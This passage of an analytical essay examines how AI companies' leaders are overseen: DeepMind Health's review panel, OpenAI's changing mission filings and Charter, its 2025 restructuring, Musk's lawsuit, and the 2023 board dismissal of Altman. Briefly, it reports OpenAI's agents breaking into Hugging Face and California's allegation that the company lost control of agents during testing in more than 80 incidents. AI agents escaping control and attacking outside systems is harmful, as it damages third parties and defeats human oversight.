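Even if someone must have discretion, others can have the power to overrule or remove that person. A surgeon decides what to cut during an operation, but the hospital can suspend the surgeon afterwards. As an invented example, suppose that a fixed rule gives the wrong answer in 30% of hard cases, a sincere and able leader in 10%, and a leader blinded by ambition in 50%. A mediocre board that corrects half of the leader's mistakes but reverses a tenth of the sound decisions would raise the sincere leader's error rate to 14% and lower the ambitious leader's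 to 30%.

| Leader | Wrong decisions, leader alone | Wrong decisions, with the board |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere and able | 10% | 14% |
| Blinded by ambition | 50% | 30% |

The board makes outcomes slightly worse under the good leader and much better under the bad one. Without a board, discretion beats the fixed rule only if the leader is more likely than not to be the good one. With a board, discretion does at least as well as the rule under either leader. Doing without the board makes sense only if one is more than 83% sure of having the good leader. All this assumes that the board fires a bad leader in time to prevent a catastrophe.

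Hassabis has himself moved towards outside control. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he proposed an American standards body for AI. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under government supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Most of the body's board members would be independent, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

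That is a governance structure, though his remark to Mallaby may have been about structures inside a single company, in which case he has not contradicted himself. The proposal also partly meets his own objection, because the benchmarks that decide which models need testing would change as AI improved. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, had made a related argument in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He thought people worried about AI safety should stop seeking commitments from companies and put their effort into building expert oversight. One can therefore doubt fixed promises without concluding that the leader should decide alone.

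### Outside overseers have motives of their own

Oversight only helps if the overseers use it well. Reviewers get little credit for reporting that nothing went wrong and may win attention with a harsh report, so they have a reason to find fault. Too much fault-finding can lead to deaths. DeepMind Health's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, which affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital and has few early symptoms. If the app worked, every month that critics delayed it would have harmed patients.

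DeepMind announced its health business in 2016 together with an Independent Review Panel of nine unpaid reviewers, an unusually bold experiment in outside scrutiny. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, writes in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that the reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements and could see any information except confidential patient data. They had a budget for their own investigations. They hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the data centre, then published its findings in full, including a handful of minor failings. Their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in what they wrote.

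Their report of June 2018 was mostly favourable. The reviewers praised the company's work with patients and its care in making Streams easy to use. But they wrote that, with public opinion turning against the technology giants, it was "hardly surprising that the public should question the motivations" of a company so close to Google. They warned that people were likely to suspect a hidden agenda. They did not believe there was one, but urged DeepMind Health to explain how it planned to make money.

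Google co-founder Sergey Brin, then president of Alphabet, complained. In public, Dominic King thanked the reviewers on the company's behalf for "holding us to account" (*DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, 2018).

One can sympathise with Brin. DeepMind had paid for scrutiny that few competitors would have allowed, and it got bad publicity in return. Huppert concedes that journalists sometimes exaggerated the panel's criticisms, because they were used to sanitised reports and took any admitted fault as a hint of something worse.

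Still, the reviewers did not act as if they wanted publicity. During a public dispute over DeepMind's access to patient records at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, they commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. The Information Commissioner, the British data regulator, later found that the trust had broken it. A sceptic might equally suspect the panel of being too close to the company, since under terms agreed by 2018 a DeepMind executive made the final decision on new reviewers.

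The reviewers also asked what would happen to DeepMind Health's promises if its managers left or Alphabet gave them contrary orders: "Could this all be ended?" They recommended that the company find ways to make its public commitments dependable even where the law did not enforce them. Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google.

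The panel ended when DeepMind Health did. A spokesperson said the panel was a structure for a British entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort, according to *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, BIIA's reprint of a Financial Times article. Huppert writes that neither group that took over the work has used an equivalent approach.

Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University, said that the promise to keep health data away from Google had been "meaningless without a contractual back-up". Huppert was less worried, because the hospitals still controlled the data. Both had a point. The company said the legal limits on the data still applied after the move to Google, but the panel, which existed only because DeepMind's leaders wanted it, ended.

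Google's next attempt to get outside advice lasted nine days. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* named eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss matters such as facial recognition. One quit within days, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Google employees protested against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over remarks they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Their petition to remove her gained almost 2,500 signatures (The Register, 2019). Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher on the council, backed the campaign and said he had not known in advance who the other members would be. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

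In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019), a member of the council, wrote that she had expected it to spend a whole day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. Google seemed to her to have chosen blunt, well-informed people who would disagree with it, and she thought everyone would be less safe because they never met. She also pointed out that nobody had meant the council to control Google.

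The council never met, so it provides little evidence about how overseers behave. The dispute does suggest that choosing overseers is political, and that a different choice would probably have offended different people. But Google chose to abolish the whole council when it could have defended James or replaced her.

A reorganisation ended the panel, at least officially, and a staff revolt ended the council, so the two cases don't simply show that Google could not bear criticism. Even so, they are weak evidence that outside overseers behave badly, and much better evidence that a company can easily end oversight it volunteered for. Overseers have motives of their own, as leaders do. Madison's solution was to set people's motives against each other, which requires an overseer whom the leader cannot dismiss.

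### Founder control protects the mission from shareholders

A company that needs billions of dollars usually has to raise the money from investors, who may care about its mission only while it is profitable. A founder with a majority of the votes can overrule them to delay a profitable model for a year or give an invention away, and they can do little except complain or sell their shares. DeepMind's founders gave up this protection when they sold the company, which is why the reviewers of its health work had to ask whether Alphabet could order it to break its promises.

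But founder control might not have changed what happened to DeepMind Health. Hassabis and Suleyman signed the announcement that moved the Streams team to Google, and called the move a "major milestone". They said that access to Google's scale was one reason they had joined it in 2014. A founder can also be generous without having control. Hassabis gave away AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, while Google owned his laboratory. "It was obviously the right thing to do," he said in an interview reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

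Voting control also lets a founder resist pressure from everyone else. A founder with 51% of the votes can hold back a dangerous model even if the other shareholders want to sell it. The same founder can also release a model to beat a competitor when the other shareholders, afraid of lawsuits, want to hold it back. Directors who object can lose their seats, and employees can protest or resign. The arrangement is only as good as the founder's judgment, for as long as the founder keeps the shares. Sutskever and Brockman made much the same objection to giving Musk control of OpenAI.

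A company can keep shareholders from overriding its mission without giving a founder the last word. A nonprofit or a group of trustees can appoint directors, as at OpenAI and Anthropic. These bodies may be weak or badly chosen, but a founder who only wants to protect the mission should be willing to let one of them hold the decisive power. Insisting on holding it personally also requires believing that the founder's judgment will stay better than theirs, which shareholders' greed does not show.

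### Somebody will build it, so better a conscientious person

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the message, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

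If conscientious people refuse to build AI and others build it anyway, the refusal mostly changes who is in charge. A careful company at the frontier can also test safeguards on the most capable models and show legislators that a precaution is affordable, which an outside critic cannot do.

However, each new founder can reason the same way about the last one. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google and DeepMind. Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, Amodei says he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements. Anthropic's founders probably had more mixed motives. A Wall Street Journal article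 carried by To Vima mentions struggles over power and credit as well as concerns about safety. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

Three times in eight years, people who distrusted those already building advanced AI responded by starting another company to build it. Each may have been right about the others. But each new company also gave the existing ones another competitor and another reason to hurry. The *OpenAI Email Archives* show that Greg Brockman had hoped OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". By June 2026, Amodei was saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "We'll see who wins in the market," according to Business Today (2026).

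The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much another competitor raises the risk of disaster. With full enmity between teams, and capability ranging from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four. In the model, newcomers behave like everyone else, whereas a conscientious founder intends to behave better.

Suppose a third team joins and always chooses full safety, while the other two keep their safety at one half. The careful team gives up so much speed that it wins only if its capability exceeds each rival's by more than one half. If every level of capability is equally likely, that happens in 1 race out of 24, so the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 48%. To win more often, the careful team would have to become less careful, which would give its rivals a reason to cut their safety further.

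Real companies have more options. Customers want reliable systems, so safety does not always slow a company down, and a careful company may persuade others to copy it. But even leaders with a reputation for caution feel the same pressure, as Amodei has conceded. In the podcast episode *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind and the Battle Over AI Safety*, Mallaby describes Hassabis as one of the few big names in AI who genuinely care about public safety, but says he lacks the power to change the race.

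The argument is also about who should build AI, not who should be able to overrule the builder. Even if Altman was right that someone would build it and that OpenAI was a better choice than Google, it would not follow that OpenAI's leaders should answer to nobody.

### What would count as evidence for trusting leaders

The best evidence for relying on leaders would be a case in which a leader accepted a real loss by refusing to do something that no law, contract or company rule forbade. If a rule forbade it, the leader may have just been obeying the rule.

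Hassabis's decision to give away AlphaFold meets part of this standard. The law did not require it, and Google might have made money by charging for the system. But it is hard to know how much Google gave up, and the decision also brought DeepMind a great deal of prestige. DeepMind Health's leaders likewise chose more scrutiny than the law required and received some bad press as a result, though the scrutiny lasted less than three years. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a stronger candidate because it meant turning down a powerful customer.

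A leader would face an even harder test if the company discovered a dangerous ability in a model it badly needed to sell, its safety framework did not cover that ability, and a competitor was about to release a similar model. If the leader withheld the model anyway, and outsiders could confirm both the danger and the lost revenue, they would have good reason to trust that leader more. They would still know little about the leader's successor or what the competitor would do.

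## What a mission statement binds: OpenAI's founding promises in its documents and in court

A mission statement constrains an organisation only if its text made the organisation give up something it would otherwise have done. Judging a leader's good faith is different, because the best evidence there is a sacrifice that no rule required.

A mission statement binds an organisation if the organisation would have acted differently without it. Suppose a charity hospital's founding deed requires it to treat patients who cannot pay, and an investor offers the hospital a fortune to turn them away. If the trustees refuse because the deed forbids it, the deed has constrained them. If they refuse only because they expect a better offer, it has not, even if they publicly credit the deed. Outsiders will find this test hard to apply, since they have to guess what the organisation would have done without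 the text. But it is more useful than asking whether OpenAI's conduct is consistent with its mission, because a skilled lawyer can argue that almost any conduct is consistent with benefiting humanity.

A mission could pass the test in three ways. A court or an official could enforce it. Directors or managers could use the text to settle an argument that would otherwise have gone the other way. Staff and donors could be prepared to withdraw their labour or money if leaders abandon it.

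### Who can enforce a mission in court

Charities have no shareholders to hold them to their purpose, so American states rely mainly on their attorneys general to do it. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California and answers to both states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI, refers to his duty to make charities comply with their founding documents and to protect their assets. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, although most of them cannot vote for either official.

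The law may also treat money given for a stated charitable purpose as a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to use it for that purpose. An attorney general can enforce such a trust, but private people can do so only if they have standing, meaning a stake in the dispute that the court recognises. Ordinary members of the public lack standing, and whether a donor has it depends on the state's law and the terms of the gift.

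Section 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* allows only shareholders to sue over how such a company's directors balance profit against the public benefit. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

OpenAI is not publicly listed. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* mentions an expected valuation of up to $1 trillion at a listing. At that value, shareholders would need $20 billion of stock to sue just before the listing, but only $2 million just after. Curry (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, that OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026, so the higher threshold applies for now. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation could each meet it alone, but the Foundation can replace the directors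 without suing.

Shareholders who clear the threshold still have a hard case to make. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. If a director without a conflict of interest fails to strike the balance, Section 365 does not treat that failure as a lack of good faith under the rules on personal liability, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so someone injured by an AI model might sue over the injury but not over the neglected mission. The right to enforce the mission belongs to shareholders, who would bear much of the cost of pursuing it.

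### How OpenAI's wording changed

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI said it would advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit without needing to earn a financial return. It used nearly the same words in its 2016 tax filing. American nonprofits must describe their mission or main activities in these annual filings, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

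| Filing for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aims to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; wants to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Now aims to build general-purpose AI, and to develop and deploy safe AI itself instead of helping the world to do so |
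| 2022 | Adds the word "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Cuts everything to one sentence: the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

The 2024 filing became public in November 2025 and drew attention for the missing word. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) presented the omission as the removal of a core value. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability linked it to OpenAI's turn towards profit.

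The phrase "safely benefits humanity" appears in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 but not in the return for 2024. "Safely" had been there for only two years, but earlier filings referred to "safe AI technology", so 2024 was the first year in which the mission statement in these filings did not mention safety at all. The new sentence closely follows the OpenAI Charter of 2018, whose mission did not include "safely" either. The wording alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI was retreating from safety or tidying up its paperwork.

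A less famous but more revealing deletion came in the 2023 filing, when OpenAI stopped telling the tax authority that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The phrase was long out of date by then, because OpenAI had been raising money from investors since 2019. The wording had not prevented OpenAI from creating a profit-making business or taking billions of dollars from Microsoft.

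OpenAI capped investors' returns in the business it created in 2019. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophic in the process. A cap in a contract has more force than a sentence in a tax return, but this one would cost investors money only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI abolished it in 2025, when that outcome seemed plausible.

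Openness is a more favourable case. OpenAI warned in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it cited that warning when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of possible misuse. It released the full model nine months later. OpenAI gave up some attention and annoyed many researchers, so the episode arguably passes the test, though the sacrifice was small because OpenAI was not yet selling a product. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". OpenAI's later secrecy about its models is much weaker evidence, since an ordinary company would also keep its research from competitors.

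### The promise to stop competing

The Charter also contains OpenAI's most demanding promise, which is to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for precautions. Keeping it would mean giving up perhaps the most valuable product in history to help a competitor, which would be clear evidence that the Charter had constrained the company.

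OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. It could argue that the situation has not arisen, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival has the right values, takes enough care and is close enough to building AGI. The Charter gives only a "typical" trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

It is unclear what "success" means here. Suppose that OpenAI and two equally capable rivals are all certain to build AGI within two years, so each has a one-in-three chance of building it first. Both rivals meet the trigger if success means building AGI at all, but neither does if it means building it first. Under the second reading, the promise would not apply in the kind of close race it was written for.

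This question is no longer remote. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, at least one competitor is probably no more than two years behind. Altman could still argue that the promise covers only projects that would reach AGI before OpenAI.

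Like the English Crown, OpenAI made a firmer, more precise promise to the party with the money, in this case Microsoft. Under their October 2025 deal, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until someone verifies that AGI exists or until 2030, whichever comes first, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's promise to the public has only the word "typical" in place of a deadline and a verification process.

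OpenAI's current position on the promise is confusing. In April 2026, Altman published five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them commits OpenAI to stop competing. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter, which contains the promise, stayed on OpenAI's website.

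OpenAI has a legal reason to keep the Charter online. In its agreement with California, it promised that the company would "publish" the Charter, which the agreement says contains the principles the company "will use" to carry out its mission. On a narrow reading, this only requires OpenAI to keep the page up. It could also mean that OpenAI told the attorney general it would follow the Charter, which is hard to reconcile with its statement in a public policy agenda in June that five other principles guide its work (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI did not mention any conflict between the two sets of principles in that agenda.

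Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He could keep that promise by stating whether the older promise to stop and assist still holds. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the annual mission report required by the agreement to confirm its position and describe any preparations. So far OpenAI has not had to sacrifice anything to honor the promise to stop and assist. That does not prove bad faith, but it would be unwise to rely on the promise in a close race.

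### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI first planned a bigger change than the recapitalization it completed in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, hired a financial adviser and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

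In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but it did not concede that its critics had been right. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent the same month, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable purpose.

OpenAI's final agreement with Attorney General Bonta requires the nonprofit and the company to have the same mission. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving a change. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release. Neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute.

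This episode passes the test of constraint more clearly than any other in OpenAI's history. OpenAI gave up its plan to free its business from the nonprofit while two officials with legal authority over charities were examining the plan. Bad publicity and Musk's lawsuit may also have contributed to the retreat, but the officials, unlike the critics, could extract specific concessions. They had this leverage because OpenAI had started as a charity and still had a charitable purpose in its certificate of incorporation. If Meta abandoned a purpose it had only posted on a website, no attorney general would have comparable powers to object.

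OpenAI still got much of what it wanted, including a conventional share structure without a cap on returns. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. That seems fair. The agreement also leaves a large gap, because the nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares that its own board may give up. Bonta would get notice if that meant a change of control, and he reserved his legal rights, but the agreement does not give him a veto.

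Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some limited evidence has since emerged. According to Not For Private Gain, the safety committee's chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. This suggests that the mission sometimes affects internal decisions, but OpenAI has not released the details needed to judge how strong the evidence is, such as how long the delays were and whether managers had wanted to go ahead.

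### The argument that the mission needs money

OpenAI responds that changing its form served the mission by paying for it. This argument predates the restructuring. OpenAI's founders anticipated needing substantial resources in their 2017 negotiations, and OpenAI's 2018 Charter again anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources". They were right about the cost. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, while Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion.

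The restructuring also gave the nonprofit a valuable stake in the business, allowing it to spend on a scale that a small charity without a commercial arm could not. In its update on the Foundation, OpenAI said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in areas including curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks, as part of a broader programme that includes an earlier $25 billion commitment.

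Still, $1 billion is about 0.6% of the $167 billion that the Foundation's shares and rights were worth at the end of 2025. Not For Private Gain points out that American law would require a private foundation to spend 5%. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell quickly, which excuses some of the delay. But if OpenAI's leaders expect AGI very soon, they have an unusually strong reason to spend early.

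A more basic problem with the argument is that if more money always helps the mission, every profitable decision serves it and the text can no longer forbid any of them. The Charter's definition of the mission does not even require OpenAI to build AGI. OpenAI wrote that it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others bring about a good outcome, although it added that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. Raising billions is necessary to be at the cutting edge but much less so to help others.

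To rescue the argument, OpenAI's defenders would have to name something profitable that it refused to do for the mission's sake. The best recent candidate is a stock market listing, which, according to Curry, OpenAI ruled out for 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. A listing could have raised an enormous sum, so postponing it may have been a real sacrifice. But a company with no mission might have waited too, since it was a poor time to sell shares. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and California announced an investigation in September. OpenAI also postponed the listing rather than cancelling it.

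### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued over OpenAI's mission, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a money-making business behind his back. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means profiting unfairly at somebody else's expense. Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* reports that he sought more than $180 billion in damages, the removal of both men from their posts, and the reversal of the conversion to a for-profit company.

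OpenAI's side replied that nobody had promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit and, as PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported, that he had known about the plans all along. The 2017 emails helped OpenAI's case because they showed Musk negotiating for control of a for-profit OpenAI, which made him a less credible defender of the charity. His conduct had less bearing on whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets, since a charity can betray its purpose even when the person complaining would have done the same.

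The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He had three years to sue from when he became aware of the conduct he complained of. The jury concluded that he had been aware of it as far back as 2021, and he did not sue until 2024. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. She dismissed the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims "as untimely", as quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI trial*.

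The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had breached its mission. Musk sued too late, so he would have lost whether or not OpenAI's leaders had kept their promises. The verdict is not proof that OpenAI stayed faithful to its purpose.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular obstacle when a mission erodes slowly. OpenAI dropped its commitment to openness from its tax filings in 2018, took on investors in 2019 and removed the cap on their returns in 2025. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that capped profits were a sensible way to fund a charity and that no harm had occurred. Once the change was unmistakable, OpenAI could argue that the donor should have noticed it earlier.

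Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and no ruling was known as of early December 2026. According to the commentary from the University of Western Australia, the appeal will probably be decided on a narrow question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have understood that OpenAI had changed. If so, a victory for Musk would only reopen the case, and any ruling on the mission itself would have to come in later proceedings.

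The lawsuit forced OpenAI to disclose information, but not to give anything up. Its leaders had to answer questions under oath, including about Altman's candour, and the testimony about the safety committee's delays emerged the same way. Few donors could afford to obtain that information. Musk could, but he also owned a competitor that stood to gain if the court damaged OpenAI.

Musk's case also shows that donors have little influence once an organisation has found other money. In 2017 OpenAI still needed its donors, so his threat to withhold funds was serious. Two years later, Microsoft's first investment was 26 times the total he had given. A donor who objects after investors have arrived can only go to court. Staff are harder to replace than donors, so their expectations may have more influence.

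### California returns to court

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and its company over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he relied on the law of public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Either could apply to a company that had never claimed to serve humanity. Although Bonta supervises charities in California, he did not accuse the Foundation of neglecting its mission.

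OpenAI's public promises still matter to the case. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's assurances about safety and security deceptive. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical reports it published and the safeguards it strengthened after the attack.

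If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it develops models and to surrender profits from the practices he objects to. That would constrain OpenAI far more than anything Musk achieved. The deception claim would also punish OpenAI for misleading people about its safety, which is easier to prove than a failure to benefit humanity. But that claim gives cautious lawyers at other AI companies a reason to promise less.

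## Whether a board can overrule a founder: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

Donors and attorneys general who want to defend OpenAI's mission have to go to court, but its directors could dismiss the chief executive themselves. In June 2023, Altman cited that power when he explained why people did not need to trust him personally. The directors dismissed him five months later. Within days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had left the board.

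### A board that answered to no investor

When OpenAI took on investors in 2019, it tried to avoid giving them control. The nonprofit's board governed the whole organization, including the new for-profit business, and owed its duty to the mission. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. They therefore had no shares that would gain value from putting revenue first. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board or who ran the company.

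Microsoft invested $13 billion on these terms. It obtained a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI sold its technology, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). GeekWire reported testimony that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the capital in the for-profit business and effectively had to approve its major transactions, though it had never refused one. But it had no say in who was chief executive, which was for the board to decide. Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, testified in 2026 that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a board's most important responsibilities, and that it is appropriate for directors to dismiss a chief executive if they decide he or she is not advancing the mission (reported by Piedmont Exedra).

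So the board had formal power over Altman, meaning the legal right to decide. Effective power is the ability to make that decision stand. A school's governors may be entitled to dismiss the head teacher, but if every teacher then threatens to resign, the governors have to choose between reversing the dismissal and losing their staff.

### 17 to 21 November 2023

Three of the board's six members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had confided his concerns about Altman to other directors, and at their request he wrote a report on Altman's leadership.

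On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. The board had six members, so they needed all four votes. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit.

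Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had known nothing in advance. Within 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff. On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters, but the directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then promised to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them.

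By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Sutskever apologised for his part in the firing and signed too. The other three directors still had a majority on the remaining board of four, and one person close to the negotiations said the three were prepared to find out whether the staff would quit.

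The directors gave in on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman and Taylor told the staff that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board. The old directors won two concessions, as neither Altman nor Brockman immediately rejoined the board and the new directors promised an independent review. But they accepted Altman's return as chief executive while they still had the votes to block it.

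### Why the dismissal did not stand

OpenAI's value lay largely in a few hundred people who were free to leave. A mass resignation is normally hard to organise, because nobody wants to go first and end up unemployed. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed most of that risk. Signing the letter also didn't commit anyone to leaving, since the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to the text in FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. The 97% who signed is therefore an upper limit on how many would have left. Altman later told the staff that "we didn't lose a single employee", so nobody knows how many were bluffing.

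Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Clark, Holmes and Victor's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that a sale of employees' shares was in its final stages when the board acted. Investors had committed up to $1 billion, according to Ben's Bites' *Open AI share sale will continue*. Divided equally among 770 people, that would be up to $1.3 million each, although former employees and other shareholders were also selling. The Information, as quoted by The Loadstar, reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to take part expected the sale to collapse or the price to fall. When Altman returned, Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the sale was back on track. It closed the following year at the original valuation, according to Gulf News.

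Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the sale, was also leading the investors' effort to bring Altman back. Fortune (2023) was told that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff letter. This is good evidence that the investors and many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, but weaker evidence of any particular employee's motives. Many evidently admired him, and the board had given them almost no reason to think he deserved to be fired.

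Microsoft's leverage came from its contracts and its wealth. It had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could continue the work if OpenAI fell apart. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk, or starting their own company. Microsoft estimated that hiring Altman and his team could cost almost $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. It could afford this, but the cost gave it good reason to prefer that Altman return to his old job.

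Altman's bargaining power came from everyone else's. He testified that he agreed to return only if the old directors left and the new board "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

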